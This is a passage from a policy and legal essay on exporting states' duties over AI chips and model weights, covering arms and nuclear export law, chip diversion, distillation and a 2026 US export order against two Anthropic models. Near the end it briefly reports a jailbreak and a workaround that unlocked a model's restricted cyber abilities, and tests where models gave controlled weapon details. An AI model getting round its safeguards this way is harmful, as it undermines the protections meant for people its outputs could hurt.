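The group has a separate list for dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. It created the list in 1992, after one party to the treaty bought such goods and used them to build specialised nuclear equipment. An earlier version of the *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* calls for the seller to obtain a statement of how and where the buyer will use the goods. The buyer must also promise not to use them, or any replica of them, for a nuclear explosive. Since 2004 the guidelines have also covered unlisted goods if the buyer may want them for a nuclear weapons programme.

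Article III.2 does not cover AI chips because they are not designed for processing plutonium. The Centre for Future Generations found in 2024 that the main multilateral agreements did not explicitly list AI computing hardware as dual-use. A government could still use the rule on unlisted goods to stop a sale to a laboratory designing nuclear weapons, but not to a buyer who wanted to train a model to hack hospitals.

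### Arms exports

The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 has no inspectors and relies on exporting governments to judge each sale. It covers eight categories of weapon, from battle tanks to small arms, as well as their ammunition and some of their parts (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Arms Trade Treaty*, 2015).

Article 6 of the Arms Trade Treaty bars a government outright from authorising a sale that would break a UN arms embargo or another treaty it has joined. It also bars a sale if the government knows at the time that the buyer would use the weapons for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes, such as attacks directed against civilians.

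If Article 6 does not forbid the sale, Article 7 requires the government to assess whether the weapons would undermine peace and security, and whether someone could use them for terrorism, organised crime or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. The government must also consider precautions, and it must refuse the sale if an "overriding risk" remains.

The treaty does not define "knowledge" or "overriding risk", so some governments have declared how they understand the terms. The United Nations' *Arms Trade Treaty*, which records who has joined, reproduces these declarations. Switzerland says a government has knowledge if reliable information gives it substantial grounds to believe that the crimes would happen, and that it must refuse a sale if harm is more likely than not despite precautions. New Zealand says it must refuse if the risk is substantial. If a government thinks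 there is a 30% chance that an army will use the rifles it buys against civilians, New Zealand's reading would probably require it to refuse the sale, but Switzerland's might not.

The Arms Trade Treaty requires less of an exporting state after delivery. If new information comes to light, the treaty only encourages the state to reassess the licence. Article 11 is stricter about diversion, which happens when weapons end up with someone other than the approved buyer. An exporting state that detects diversion must respond, for example by warning the countries affected.

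China, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea are among the 118 parties to the Arms Trade Treaty. The United States signed it in 2013 but told the UN in July 2019 that it did not intend to join, and Taiwan is not on the UN's list of parties. The treaty therefore does not bind the two governments with the most direct control over AI chips. Most chips also fall outside the eight categories of arms it covers. Article 4 covers parts only when the exporter sends them in a form that makes it possible to assemble a weapon, which might include a complete kit for an attack drone but not a box of chips.

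### Helping another state to break the law

In 2001 the International Law Commission adopted a rule on complicity as Article 16 of its articles on state responsibility. In the wording that Nolte and Aust quote, a state is responsible for aiding or assisting another state's wrongful act if it knows the circumstances of the act and if the act would also be wrongful if the helping state committed it. The rule does not list specific goods, so help can take many forms. Moynihan (2016) gives the example of countries that stayed out of the 2003 invasion of Iraq but let the invading forces use their airspace or territory.

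Lawyers disagree about what state of mind a helper must have to be responsible. The Commission's commentary, as the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* summarises it, requires the helper to intend the wrongful act to happen. A government that licenses chips for a foreign army only to collect tax on the sale, knowing that the army will use them to pick out civilian targets, arguably lacks that intention. The *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (2023) propose a much looser test, under which it is enough that the helper should have known. The difference matters a lot for chips because an exporter rarely wants the harm but could often have found out more.

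Article 16 also covers only help to "another State", but most buyers of AI chips are companies. An article in Just Security raises the question of whether the rule applies when a government helps a non-state armed group. As worded, Article 16 does not cover help to armed groups or companies, unless the law treats their conduct as a state's own.

Nicaragua tested these rules in March 2024 when it sued Germany over its military exports to Israel and asked for urgent measures to stop them. Nicaragua said that Germany had licensed more than €326 million of exports in 2023, over ten times as much as in 2022, and must have known how Israel was likely to use them in Gaza. Germany replied that it checked every licence for a clear risk of genocide or serious war crimes. It also said that 98% of its licences since 7 October 2023 were for equipment other than "war weapons", a category that German law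 regulates more strictly.

In its order in *Alleged Breaches of Certain International Obligations* (2024), the International Court of Justice declined, by fifteen votes to one, to impose any measures on Germany. The court noted Germany's licensing process and the fall in the value of new licences, from about €200 million in October 2023 to about €1 million in March 2024, but did not say how much weight it gave each fact. It did not decide whether Germany's exports were legal, but the order suggests that an exporter is in a better position if it examines each sale and reacts to events.

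The court also reminded all states of their obligations when they transfer arms to parties to a conflict. It repeated that the duty to prevent genocide, which it had applied to Serbia in the Bosnian Genocide case, requires a state to use all means reasonably available to it. This duty covers more than weapons, so if an army were using imported chips to plan a genocide, a government that knew or should have known of the risk would probably have to stop supplying the chips.

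| Rule | What it demands of an exporter | Whether it covers AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article III.2 | Supply only if the nuclear material will be under safeguards | No |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines | Obtain promises about use, protection and resale | Only if the buyer may want them for a nuclear weapons programme |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Refuse if it knows of planned atrocities or finds an overriding risk | Only in a shipment of parts that someone can assemble into a weapon |
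| Article 16 on complicity | Do not knowingly help another state's wrongful act | Yes, if a state commits the act |
| Duty to prevent genocide | Use all reasonable means once it knows or should know of a serious risk | Yes |

The most precise rules do not cover ordinary sales of AI chips, and the rules that do cover chips depend on what the exporter knew. Four sales show how much an exporter's knowledge can vary.

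### A chip in a Russian drone

In July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three civilians. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons*, an opinion piece that relays reporting by the *New York Times*, says that Ukrainian investigators and other experts found that the wreckage contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small, low-power computer that is good at recognising objects in video. People had sent the drone to the area, but its AI system reportedly selected the target.

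The article does not explain how the chip reached Russia. The United States has restricted chip exports to Russia since its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, so the chip probably went through a reseller. There is no evidence that US officials knew about this chip. Without that knowledge, the United States was not complicit in the attack, even if the attack was a war crime.

It is easy to anticipate that someone will put a small computer that recognises objects into a drone, although Help Net Security says that people can repurpose such components in ways that manufacturers did not anticipate. It is hard to foresee which of the many buyers will use one this way. Expecting misuse in general is too vague to establish complicity, but it is a good reason to trace the chips that investigators recover. If Ukraine sent Washington the serial numbers and they led to one dealer, any further sale to that dealer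 would be much harder to excuse.

Limits on quantity would not have helped, because a drone needs only one chip.

### A cluster for a foreign developer

Suppose a company abroad orders 50,000 H100 chips to build a chatbot for banks. Its country has no law on testing AI models. Two years later, the company releases a model that can break into computer networks, and a gang uses it to shut down hospitals in several countries.

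The exporter could not have known what the model would be able to do, because the model did not exist yet. But the size of the order was a warning, because 50,000 of these chips, at their ideal speed, could repeat all of GPT-4's training in less than five days. According to AI Frontiers, 100 of the 103 models that Chinese developers created in 2024 were trained on US hardware, so an exporter should expect foreign customers to use its chips to train models. The exporter could also have found out before the sale that nobody in the buyer's country would inspect the developer.

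No existing rule on suppliers clearly forbids this sale. The chips are neither weapons nor nuclear equipment, and the buyer is a company. But the nuclear rules are the best template for a new duty, because they depend on something the exporter can check in advance. A chip exporter can ask whether anyone will have the power to test a model, even though it cannot foresee what the model will do. The nuclear guidelines also extend some promises to goods that a buyer makes with the supplied equipment. A chip exporter could similarly attach conditions to the models that a buyer trains with the chips.

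However, nuclear inspectors have an easier job. They can weigh uranium and check whether any is missing, whereas there is no agreed way to measure how dangerous an AI model is. Inspectors of AI developers would have to judge how carefully each developer tests and protects its models. The Non-Proliferation Treaty could also rely on the IAEA, which already existed. A state exporting chips would have to arrange inspections itself or with the buyer's government, as the United States and the UAE do in jointly overseeing the safeguards on chips in the Gulf.

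The developer's own government has the main duty to supervise it. The exporting state has a narrower duty not to supply chips for frontier training when it can see that nobody will supervise the developer.

### A cluster for hospital research

Now suppose a university hospital orders 200 of the same chips to look for early signs of cancer in scans. This is a normal number for research. The Centre for Future Generations mentions several US universities with 100 to 300 H100s each, and thinks treating every chip as dual-use may be an overreaction.

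The hospital would need more than three years to repeat GPT-4's training, even if its chips always ran at their ideal speed and did nothing else, so it is a poor place to train a frontier model in secret. The chips could still be dangerous, because the hospital, or a criminal who broke into its network, could use them to run fifteen copies of a trillion-weight model that someone else had trained.

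This risk does not justify refusing the sale, because many other computers could run the model and patients would lose the benefit of the research. The exporter knows who the buyer is and has no reason to doubt the stated use. The buyer's promise to keep the chips reasonably secure and not resell them would be enough.

### Resale through a third country

A new company in a third country could order 20,000 H100s, supposedly for a local data centre, and then send them on to a buyer that the exporter would have refused. AI Frontiers cites reports that smugglers took tens to hundreds of thousands of US chips to China in 2024, so this possibility is well known.

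What the exporter should have known depends on the evidence available to it. An H100 uses up to about 700 watts, so 20,000 of them need up to about 14 megawatts. If the buyer's building has a supply of only 2 megawatts, the exporter should realize that the chips are going somewhere else. A reseller with a suitable building and a good record might deceive even a careful government. Once the deception is discovered, however, the exporter can no longer use its trust in that reseller as an excuse.

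Nuclear and arms export rules both offer useful terms for dealing with resale. The nuclear guidelines advise restraint when resale is a risk because the buyer's country lacks effective export controls. The Arms Trade Treaty requires exporters to assess the risk of diversion before a sale. However, a condition against resale would not cover remote use. According to AI Frontiers, the Chinese developers ByteDance and Alibaba remotely use large numbers of US chips located in Malaysia and other Southeast Asian countries. An exporter that cares about who trains models would also have to set terms for renting the chips.

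An exporting state owes other countries a duty to prevent resale of its chips only to the extent that resale endangers them. Smuggling can break the exporting state's law without harming other countries. If the final buyer uses smuggled chips to train a translation model, for example, the United States may have lost an advantage over a rival, but people in Brazil are no worse off.

### Objections from the many uses of chips and from other suppliers

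AI chips are general-purpose goods, and a steel exporter, for example, does not have to answer for every use of its steel. This is a good objection to a broad duty to control chips, but it does not rule out conditions on large clusters. Many of the goods on the nuclear dual-use list also have industrial uses, and suppliers still attach conditions to them. They keep the list short by choosing only items that are significant for nuclear weapons and practical to control. A condition on orders of tens of thousands of advanced chips could meet similar criteria. Extending it to every chip could not, because there are too many chips and most of their uses are harmless.

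Exporters also argue that refusing is pointless:

1. A state has no duty to refuse a sale if refusing would prevent no harm.
2. If one state refuses to sell AI chips, another will sell the buyer equivalent ones.
3. So refusing would prevent no harm.
4. So the state has no duty to refuse.

The second premise is weak for large orders of advanced chips. AI Frontiers gives an estimate of 805,000 Huawei AI chips for 2025, far below demand in China, and says Huawei was not yet exporting them. Huawei did not plan to have a chip that matched Nvidia's H200 before the end of 2027. A developer outside China therefore could not easily have replaced 50,000 Nvidia chips. The premise is more plausible for the small computers in drones, which do not need the latest technology, and it could become true of advanced chips if Huawei catches up.

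Exporters can also agree not to undercut each other. When a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group refuses to sell a dual-use item, it notifies the others, and they consult it before approving the same kind of sale. This arrangement does not stop a seller outside the group, but it prevents a buyer from going from one member to the next until one agrees.

The first premise is reasonable when the aim is to prevent harm, but it fails when the exporter knows that the buyer is planning a crime. A man who sells petrol to someone who has just threatened to burn down a house does wrong, even if there is another petrol station across the road. Similarly, under the commentary on Article 16, the help must contribute significantly but need not be essential.

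### Whether export controls serve anyone but the exporter

A sceptic could say that governments control chips to stay ahead and talk about safety afterwards, and US policy offers plenty of evidence for this. AI Frontiers quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, as saying "Winning the AI race = market share." In April 2025 the United States tightened its controls on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. It reversed this within months and announced in December that it would also allow sales of the H200. Concern for the rest of the world does not explain these changes well, since the H200 is more powerful than the chip the United States had restricted in April.

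An exporter can have a duty even if it restricts chip sales for selfish reasons. A factory owner who installs a filter only to avoid a fine still has a duty to the neighbours to install it. The motive matters because it affects which buyers the exporter refuses. A government that wants an advantage will refuse a careful rival and supply a careless ally, while one that is trying to protect other countries would ask both buyers who inspects their developers.

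The Nuclear Suppliers Group applies its terms to its own members, most of which import nuclear goods and have to make the same promises as other importers. But in 2008 it made an exception for India, which has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation. India had promised, among other things, to separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones and put the civilian plants under safeguards. There were arguments for the exception, but a small country would probably not have got it.

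### Poorer countries' access to chips

A hospital in Kenya has as much use for an AI cancer model as one in California, and it has fewer doctors. If exporters refuse too many sales, or set conditions that only rich countries can afford to meet, poorer countries will face the risks of AI without many of the benefits.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has provisions meant to avoid this problem. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes without discrimination. It also requires countries that can help others develop peaceful nuclear energy to do so, with particular attention to developing areas. Under Article III.3, safeguards must not hold back the parties' economic or technological development.

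No treaty gives countries a right to AI chips comparable to the right to peaceful nuclear energy in Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That right was part of a bargain in which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to inspections. No such bargain exists for AI, so a country such as Kenya cannot argue that an exporter owes it chips in return for a promise. It can still argue that export conditions should be the same for everyone and that a buyer who meets them should normally be able to buy.

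Governments outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group have complained that it tries to deprive them of nuclear technology and sets conditions without consulting them. The group replies that its members have refused exports to only a few parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that almost all refusals concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. This is the group's own account, and it does not address the complaint about consultation. Chip exporters would face the same complaint if they set the conditions alone.

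AI Frontiers suggests renting out chips in US data centres instead of selling them. The provider could check who its customers are, watch for large training runs and cut off anyone who broke the rules. Renting would suit the hospital if it only needed the chips occasionally. But the hospital would have to send its patients' scans abroad, and it could lose access overnight, as Anthropic's foreign customers did in June 2026. Renting would also increase the exporting state's responsibility, because it would also host the data centres and could no longer say that the chips were outside its control.

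### The duty that remains

The duty to act on knowledge has the firmest basis, since some of it is already law. It applies to a single drone chip as well as to a large cluster, even if the buyer could go to another supplier. It has to include a duty to make reasonable enquiries, or a government could avoid it by never asking who the buyer was. The enquiries can be brief for 200 chips in a hospital but should be thorough for an order of 50,000.

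When chips are going to a cluster large enough to train frontier models, the exporter should act before the sale, because by the time it learns about a dangerous model, the chips have already been used to train it. The exporter should attach end-use conditions, which limit who may use the chips, where and for what, and should sell only if someone will supervise the training. This duty is mostly moral for now. It rests on the exporter's contribution to the risk and on the control it has before delivery.

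An exporter has no general duty to refuse sales of AI chips. It should refuse if it knows the buyer intends serious harm, or if the buyer of a large cluster rejects reasonable conditions or has already broken them.

Exporters of memory and chip-making machines have less information about the final buyers. A Dutch lithography machine may make chips for hundreds of customers over many years, and the Dutch government cannot ask about customers who have not ordered anything yet. It can ask which factory will use the machine and where that factory's chips usually go. The government that licenses the finished chips can much more easily ask about the final buyer, so it has most of the duty to set conditions.

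## What changes when the dangerous thing can be copied

A government cannot count the copies of a model the way it can count the chips it licenses for export. Mistral Large 4, from the French developer Mistral AI, has 1.05 trillion weights, which at two bytes each make a file of about 2.1 terabytes. The file would fit on a drive the size of a stick of chewing gum, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send it abroad in about 28 minutes.

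The chips needed to train a frontier model are much harder to move. Twenty thousand H100s, which could have trained GPT-4 in about twelve days running at their theoretical top speed, fill 2,500 servers. At about 130 kilograms each, the servers would weigh about 325 tonnes in total and take about three Boeing 747 freighter loads to carry. *How lobsters and prosthetic baby bumps entered the AI chip debate* (Combs, 2025) compares the size of Nvidia's newer Blackwell system to that of a car.

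The title refers to two smuggling stories that Anthropic included in a letter defending US chip controls. In one, Chinese customs officers found 202 processors inside a woman's false pregnancy belly. In the other, Hong Kong officers reportedly found 70 graphics cards in a box of live lobsters. Nvidia objected that large, heavy AI electronics are not smuggled that way, and Combs agrees that the parts in both stories were far less powerful than AI chips. Someone smuggling a model would not need to hide any hardware, because a model can be copied electronically.

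### Which assumptions about physical goods still hold

Nuclear and arms export rules depend partly on the fact that a seller who ships a physical good, such as a centrifuge, no longer has it. Governments can therefore track who has centrifuges, and a buyer who passes one on gives it up. AI model weights can be copied, so a developer that sends them to someone still has them, as does anyone who passes them on. A buyer can promise not to share the weights, but it loses nothing by breaking the promise.

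When a physical item such as uranium is stolen, inspectors can find that it is missing. A thief who copies model weights leaves the original untouched, so the developer's only evidence would be some trace of the copying, such as an unexplained transfer in its network logs. A thief could spread a 2.1-terabyte transfer over a month, at about the data rate of one person streaming a film in high definition.

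Customs officers can inspect physical goods at the border, but a model's weights can cross it in encrypted traffic that looks like any other. When someone abroad uses a model over the internet, the weights do not move, and only the questions and answers cross the border.

A seller can sometimes recover physical goods such as rifles, but nobody can reliably recall model weights, because a recipient who returned the file could keep a copy. If the developer instead runs the model on machines it controls, it can immediately cut off users anywhere in the world, so remote access is easier to withdraw than rifles.

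Export controls work best when supply is limited. This condition holds for the chips that run a model, which are still scarce, but not for the model's weights, because anyone with one copy can make a thousand more for the price of the storage.

### Four ways an ability can spread

People abroad can obtain a model's abilities by stealing its weights, downloading weights the developer has published, using the model remotely, or training another model on its answers (distillation).

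| Route | What crosses the border | Whether the host state can see it | Whether anyone can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | The weights | Only if the developer notices and reports it | Only by finding every copy |
| Open release | The weights, to anyone who wants them | It can see the release, but not what people do with the file | No |
| Remote use | Questions and answers | Only through the developer's records | The developer can end access, but not take back its answers |
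| Distillation | A very large number of questions and answers | Only if the developer spots the pattern | No, once the rival has saved the answers |

In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* notes that an adversary with a model's weights can run it without the developer's restrictions, modify it for malicious purposes or study it to develop a competitor.

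The developer of an open-weight model can remove the weights from its website, but this does not affect copies that people have already downloaded. Nayyar (2026), in *‘It is a Riddle, Wrapped in a Mystery, inside an Enigma’*, considers the most attractive open models to be Chinese. He also cites reports from July 2026 that Beijing had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. China could stop future releases this way, but it could not withdraw earlier ones.

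Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open models trail the best closed models by about four months. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January, a model that anyone can download might have it by about May. But the estimate is for general ability, and a particular skill, such as finding flaws in software, could take more or less time to spread. The gap would grow if the leading developers of open models stopped publishing them.

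Remote users can get dangerous information from a model without having its weights. In tests described by Just Security, the Law Reform Institute asked public models from four leading US developers for technical details of military equipment. In at least one category of equipment, every model gave information that US law would probably treat as controlled. The testers asked straightforward questions and did not try to bypass safeguards. They did not build anything to check the answers, so it is unclear how useful the information would be to someone making a weapon.

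Distillation uses the same kind of access on a larger scale. Ten million answers of 500 words each would take up about 30 gigabytes, one seventieth of the size of Mistral Large 4's weights. A rival that collected them would still need its own chips for training, and its model would learn only what the answers reveal. But the rival could skip much of the work of finding out how to get good answers, and its model might lack the original's safeguards.

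Most public evidence of distillation comes from the companies that complain about it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Anthropic has often warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories extract its models' abilities by questioning them systematically. In June 2026 Anthropic accused Alibaba of doing this, according to a Reuters report that Nayyar cites. Anthropic is in a good position to know because it has records of how customers use its models, but it also competes with these companies and supports chip controls against China. Even if it is right about the questioning, it is hard to tell how much of a rival's progress came from the answers and how much from the rival's own research.

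### What a duty can rest on after copying

It is natural to think that a state has a special duty over a dangerous model because the model is in its custody, just as a zoo has a duty over its tiger. Copying causes trouble for this view:

1. Suppose that a state has a special duty over a model only because the model is in its custody.
2. Once someone takes a copy abroad, the state no longer has sole custody.
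3. So either the duty ends, or every state with a copy on its territory now has the same duty.
4. If the duty ends, a state can get rid of it by guarding the model badly.
5. If every state with a copy has the duty, a state that had no part in making the model owes as much as the state that let it out.
6. Neither result is acceptable, so the duty must rest on something that copying does not change.

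If a tiger escapes, the zoo still has to warn the neighbours and help catch it. The zoo no longer has custody of the tiger, so these duties must have another basis, such as the zoo's role in bringing the tiger to the town and letting it escape. The example therefore supports the conclusion, though it may seem to show that the third premise leaves out an option.

The fifth premise needs a qualification. Under the general duty, any state must act if it knows or should know that criminals are running a copy on its territory. But that duty cannot explain why the host state should have acted before any copies existed.

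The duty could instead rest on one of three things.

- Origin: the state where the developer made the model remains its state of origin however many copies exist. The Soviet Union had lost control of Cosmos 954 before the satellite fell on Canada, but it still paid. Origin supports duties to warn other states and help repair the damage, although it does not give the state any power to stop a copy.
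- Authority over the developer: the host state can still give the developer orders after a copy gets out. It can make the company explain what the model can do, and it can make it test and protect the next model.
- Control of compute: anyone who runs a copy needs chips. The data-centre state can switch them off, and the exporting state may be able to limit how many a buyer gets. Neither has to be the state where the developer made the model.

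It is not always clear which state a dangerous ability comes from. If a company in Brazil further trains an open French model to attack computers, the new ability comes partly from Brazil. Each state's share of the duty should then depend on what it allowed its own developer to do and what it could have foreseen.

### Four cases

Suppose criminals steal the weights of a US developer's model and run them on rented chips in Malaysia to attack hospitals in Portugal. The US government cannot switch off their copy, but it can make the developer reveal which attacks the model is good at and how to recognise them, then share this with Portugal. Malaysia can shut down the machines once it learns which ones the criminals are using. The United States would be in breach of its duty if it had failed to require reasonable precautions, since published security standards already exist, but the theft alone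 would not be a breach.

If the developer publishes the same weights openly, the host state has a stronger duty, because it can find out about the release in advance and ask for tests or stop it. After the release, its authority over the developer is of little use for retrieving the copies.

The risk of copying is not a good reason to ban all open releases. A hospital in Kenya can run an open model on its own machines without worrying that a foreign government will cut it off. If a model is no more dangerous than others that people can already download, publishing it adds little risk. But the host state cannot know this without testing the model, and testing after release is too late to prevent copying.

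In a third case, a Chinese developer trains an equally capable model four months after the American one, without access to it. China, not the United States, is the new model's state of origin and has authority over its developer, so China has the main duty. The United States still has a duty over its own model, though restricting that model now prevents less harm. It also knows from its own tests what a model of this kind can do, so its warnings would be useful to other countries.

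If the Chinese developer had distilled the American model, the United States would be one of several contributors. It could have required the American developer to watch for customers who send suspiciously large numbers of questions. But its duty to do so would be weaker than a duty to prevent theft, because the questions look much like ordinary use and the Chinese developer did the training.

Suppose a US developer dislikes a new safety law and moves its offices, staff and weights to the UAE. If duty depended on custody, the US duty would end when the last server left. If it depended on authority, the duty for models the company makes in the UAE would pass to that country, while the United States would keep its duties for older models because they were developed there.

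Before the move, the United States also has a chance to object. Taking the weights abroad transfers the weights themselves, so it fits the usual meaning of an export much better than remote use does. Before a host state lets a developer leave, it should ask how the developer will be supervised in the new country. Letting a developer move to a country where nobody will inspect it is similar to selling a large cluster of chips to an unsupervised buyer.

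In all four cases, the host state can do most before the weights leave the developer's control. It still has duties afterward, but they are smaller and mostly involve warning and helping others. The US government has tried to control the earlier stage with export law.

### The 2025 rule on weights

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security introduced a licence requirement for model weights, which applied only to the most advanced closed models. *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) presents it together with new controls on chips. The rule also set security conditions for storing advanced models in riskier countries, but it did not cover models whose weights were freely available to the public, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*.

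A developer would therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to one company in some countries, but not to publish them for the whole world. This seems backwards as a way of preventing harm, but it makes more sense as law. US export rules generally do not cover published information, partly to protect free speech, and a licence cannot control a file that everyone already has. Few developers would have published an expensive model just to avoid applying for a licence. Even so, a rule with this exception could not have fulfilled a host state's duty over open releases.

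The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* also connected weights with computing power. It listed as a warning sign for cloud companies a customer headquartered in certain countries that wanted help training a model whose weights the rule would control.

The control on weights never came into practical use. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration began to withdraw the rule and told officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. A new rule formally removed the control in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The United States, which hosts most of the world's leading developers, therefore has no general licence requirement designed for frontier weights.

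### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The June 2026 order against Anthropic covered access to models as well as the models themselves. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave a limited group access to Mythos 5, which had stronger cyber abilities. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence before it exported or transferred either model. The requirement applied to all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026, carrying a Bloomberg report) says Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

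Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic cut off Americans too because it could not separate them from foreign users at short notice. By the company's account, the jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws in it. This reportedly revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

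Anthropic argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in a statute.

The government gave a different explanation. Lutnick's letter mentioned a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told Congress that the order was "based on our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that the order had not needed a review by other government departments.

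Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave Fable 5 users Mythos 5's full cyber abilities. An unnamed senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" and thought the company had not taken the problem seriously. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials had asked the company to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes without giving any details.

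If the workaround bypassed all the safeguards, the government had a good reason to act quickly. If Anthropic's description is right, the order prevented very little, since attackers could have used other models. Neither side has published enough to settle this. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), four members of Congress rightly asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability, and whether the department had tested them all to the same standard.

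On 26 June Lutnick let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again but reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Commerce Department withdrew all the controls on 30 June. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Fable 5 began to return the next day. Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively, DW reports. Lutnick's announcement referred to the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

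### Whether access is an export

The order's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. One is a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Restricting every foreigner in the world on these grounds was unprecedented.

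An export licence can also be required only if there is an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security had advised companies that remote use of software was not an export if the user did not receive the technology or the source code. Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought it had none. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

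The Harvard Law Review essay considers how the government might defend the order. Giving a foreigner the weights probably counts as releasing technology. A user who only asks questions never sees the weights, but the government could argue that access still amounts to release because the user might distil the model. The essay finds this unconvincing because US rules treat ordinary software differently. Companies may give foreigners in the United States the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer could laboriously recover some of the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a controlled release.

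This argument is good on the law but weaker on the danger, because a competent rival might gain much more from millions of a model's answers than from taking apart a program. A host state worried about distillation needs a law written specifically to address it, perhaps one that covers unusually heavy use and exempts ordinary questions.

The government could also try to control the models' answers. Just Security argues that instructions for making a controlled weapon part are controlled information whether an engineer or a model wrote them, and that the company providing the model is probably the exporter. However, the company often cannot verify who is asking or where they are, and an expert can take hours to classify a single answer. The June order avoided these problems by covering the models as a whole, but it also blocked much harmless use.

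The order worked because Anthropic still controlled the weights. If the company had published them, the order would not have stopped the downloaded copies from running. The US government used its authority over a developer, even though the letter used the language of exports. An ordinary safety law could use that authority more precisely, for example by requiring the developer to fix a jailbreak before offering the model to anyone. The order's terms applied only to foreigners, although a criminal in Texas can do as much damage to a Portuguese hospital as one in Brazil.

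The partial return of Mythos 5 also favoured Americans. The government approved access for US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, which could then use the model to find and repair their own weaknesses. Foreign hospitals needed to do the same. Nayyar notes that the US government had not consulted its allies before the order, and that the French president called the order "strictly nationalist". A government may reasonably start with defenders it knows, but if it owes a duty to people abroad, it should also plan how to reach their defenders.

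### The reply that copies still need chips

A stolen copy of a model's weights is harmless until someone runs it. At two bytes per weight, just holding one copy of Mistral Large 4 in memory takes 27 H100s, which would cost more than $900,000 at the chip's release price. A state that controls access to chips therefore keeps some influence over the use of copies it cannot find.

US policy has moved in this direction. The November 2026 rule that removed the control on weights also requires a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that will supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Until then, Chinese companies could apparently rent such chips abroad lawfully, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* explains. The rule raises a legal problem familiar from the June order, because the bureau had previously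 advised that supplying computing power was not subject to its export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The rule is better suited to limiting training than to stopping copies. Its threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. At their ideal speed, these chips would need about ten months to repeat GPT-4's training, and the model would be even more out of date by then. But they could hold more than two dozen copies of Mistral Large 4. The threshold also concerns companies from particular countries, so it would not apply to a gang in São Paulo that rented 27 chips.

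Running a given ability also tends to take less hardware over time. Engineers can store each weight less precisely, usually with some loss of quality. At half a byte per weight, Mistral Large 4 would take about 525 gigabytes and fit on seven H100s. These would use about 5 kilowatts, roughly as much as two electric kettles, so nobody could find them from electricity bills. Developers also learn to get similar results from smaller models. If the number of chips needed for an ability fell by half every year, an ability that needed 27 chips would need only one after five years. The real rate could be faster or slower, but export controls would have to cover more and more ordinary computers to keep the same effect.

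Chips matter for longer when the harm requires a lot of computing power. One copy of a stolen model might be enough to break into a hospital, but attacking thousands of hospitals in the same week would probably take many copies, and using the model to develop a better one would take even more computing power. Limits on large clusters could still hinder these larger projects after a single copy became cheap to run. They would be less effective against a country that makes its own chips or bought enough of them before the limits began.

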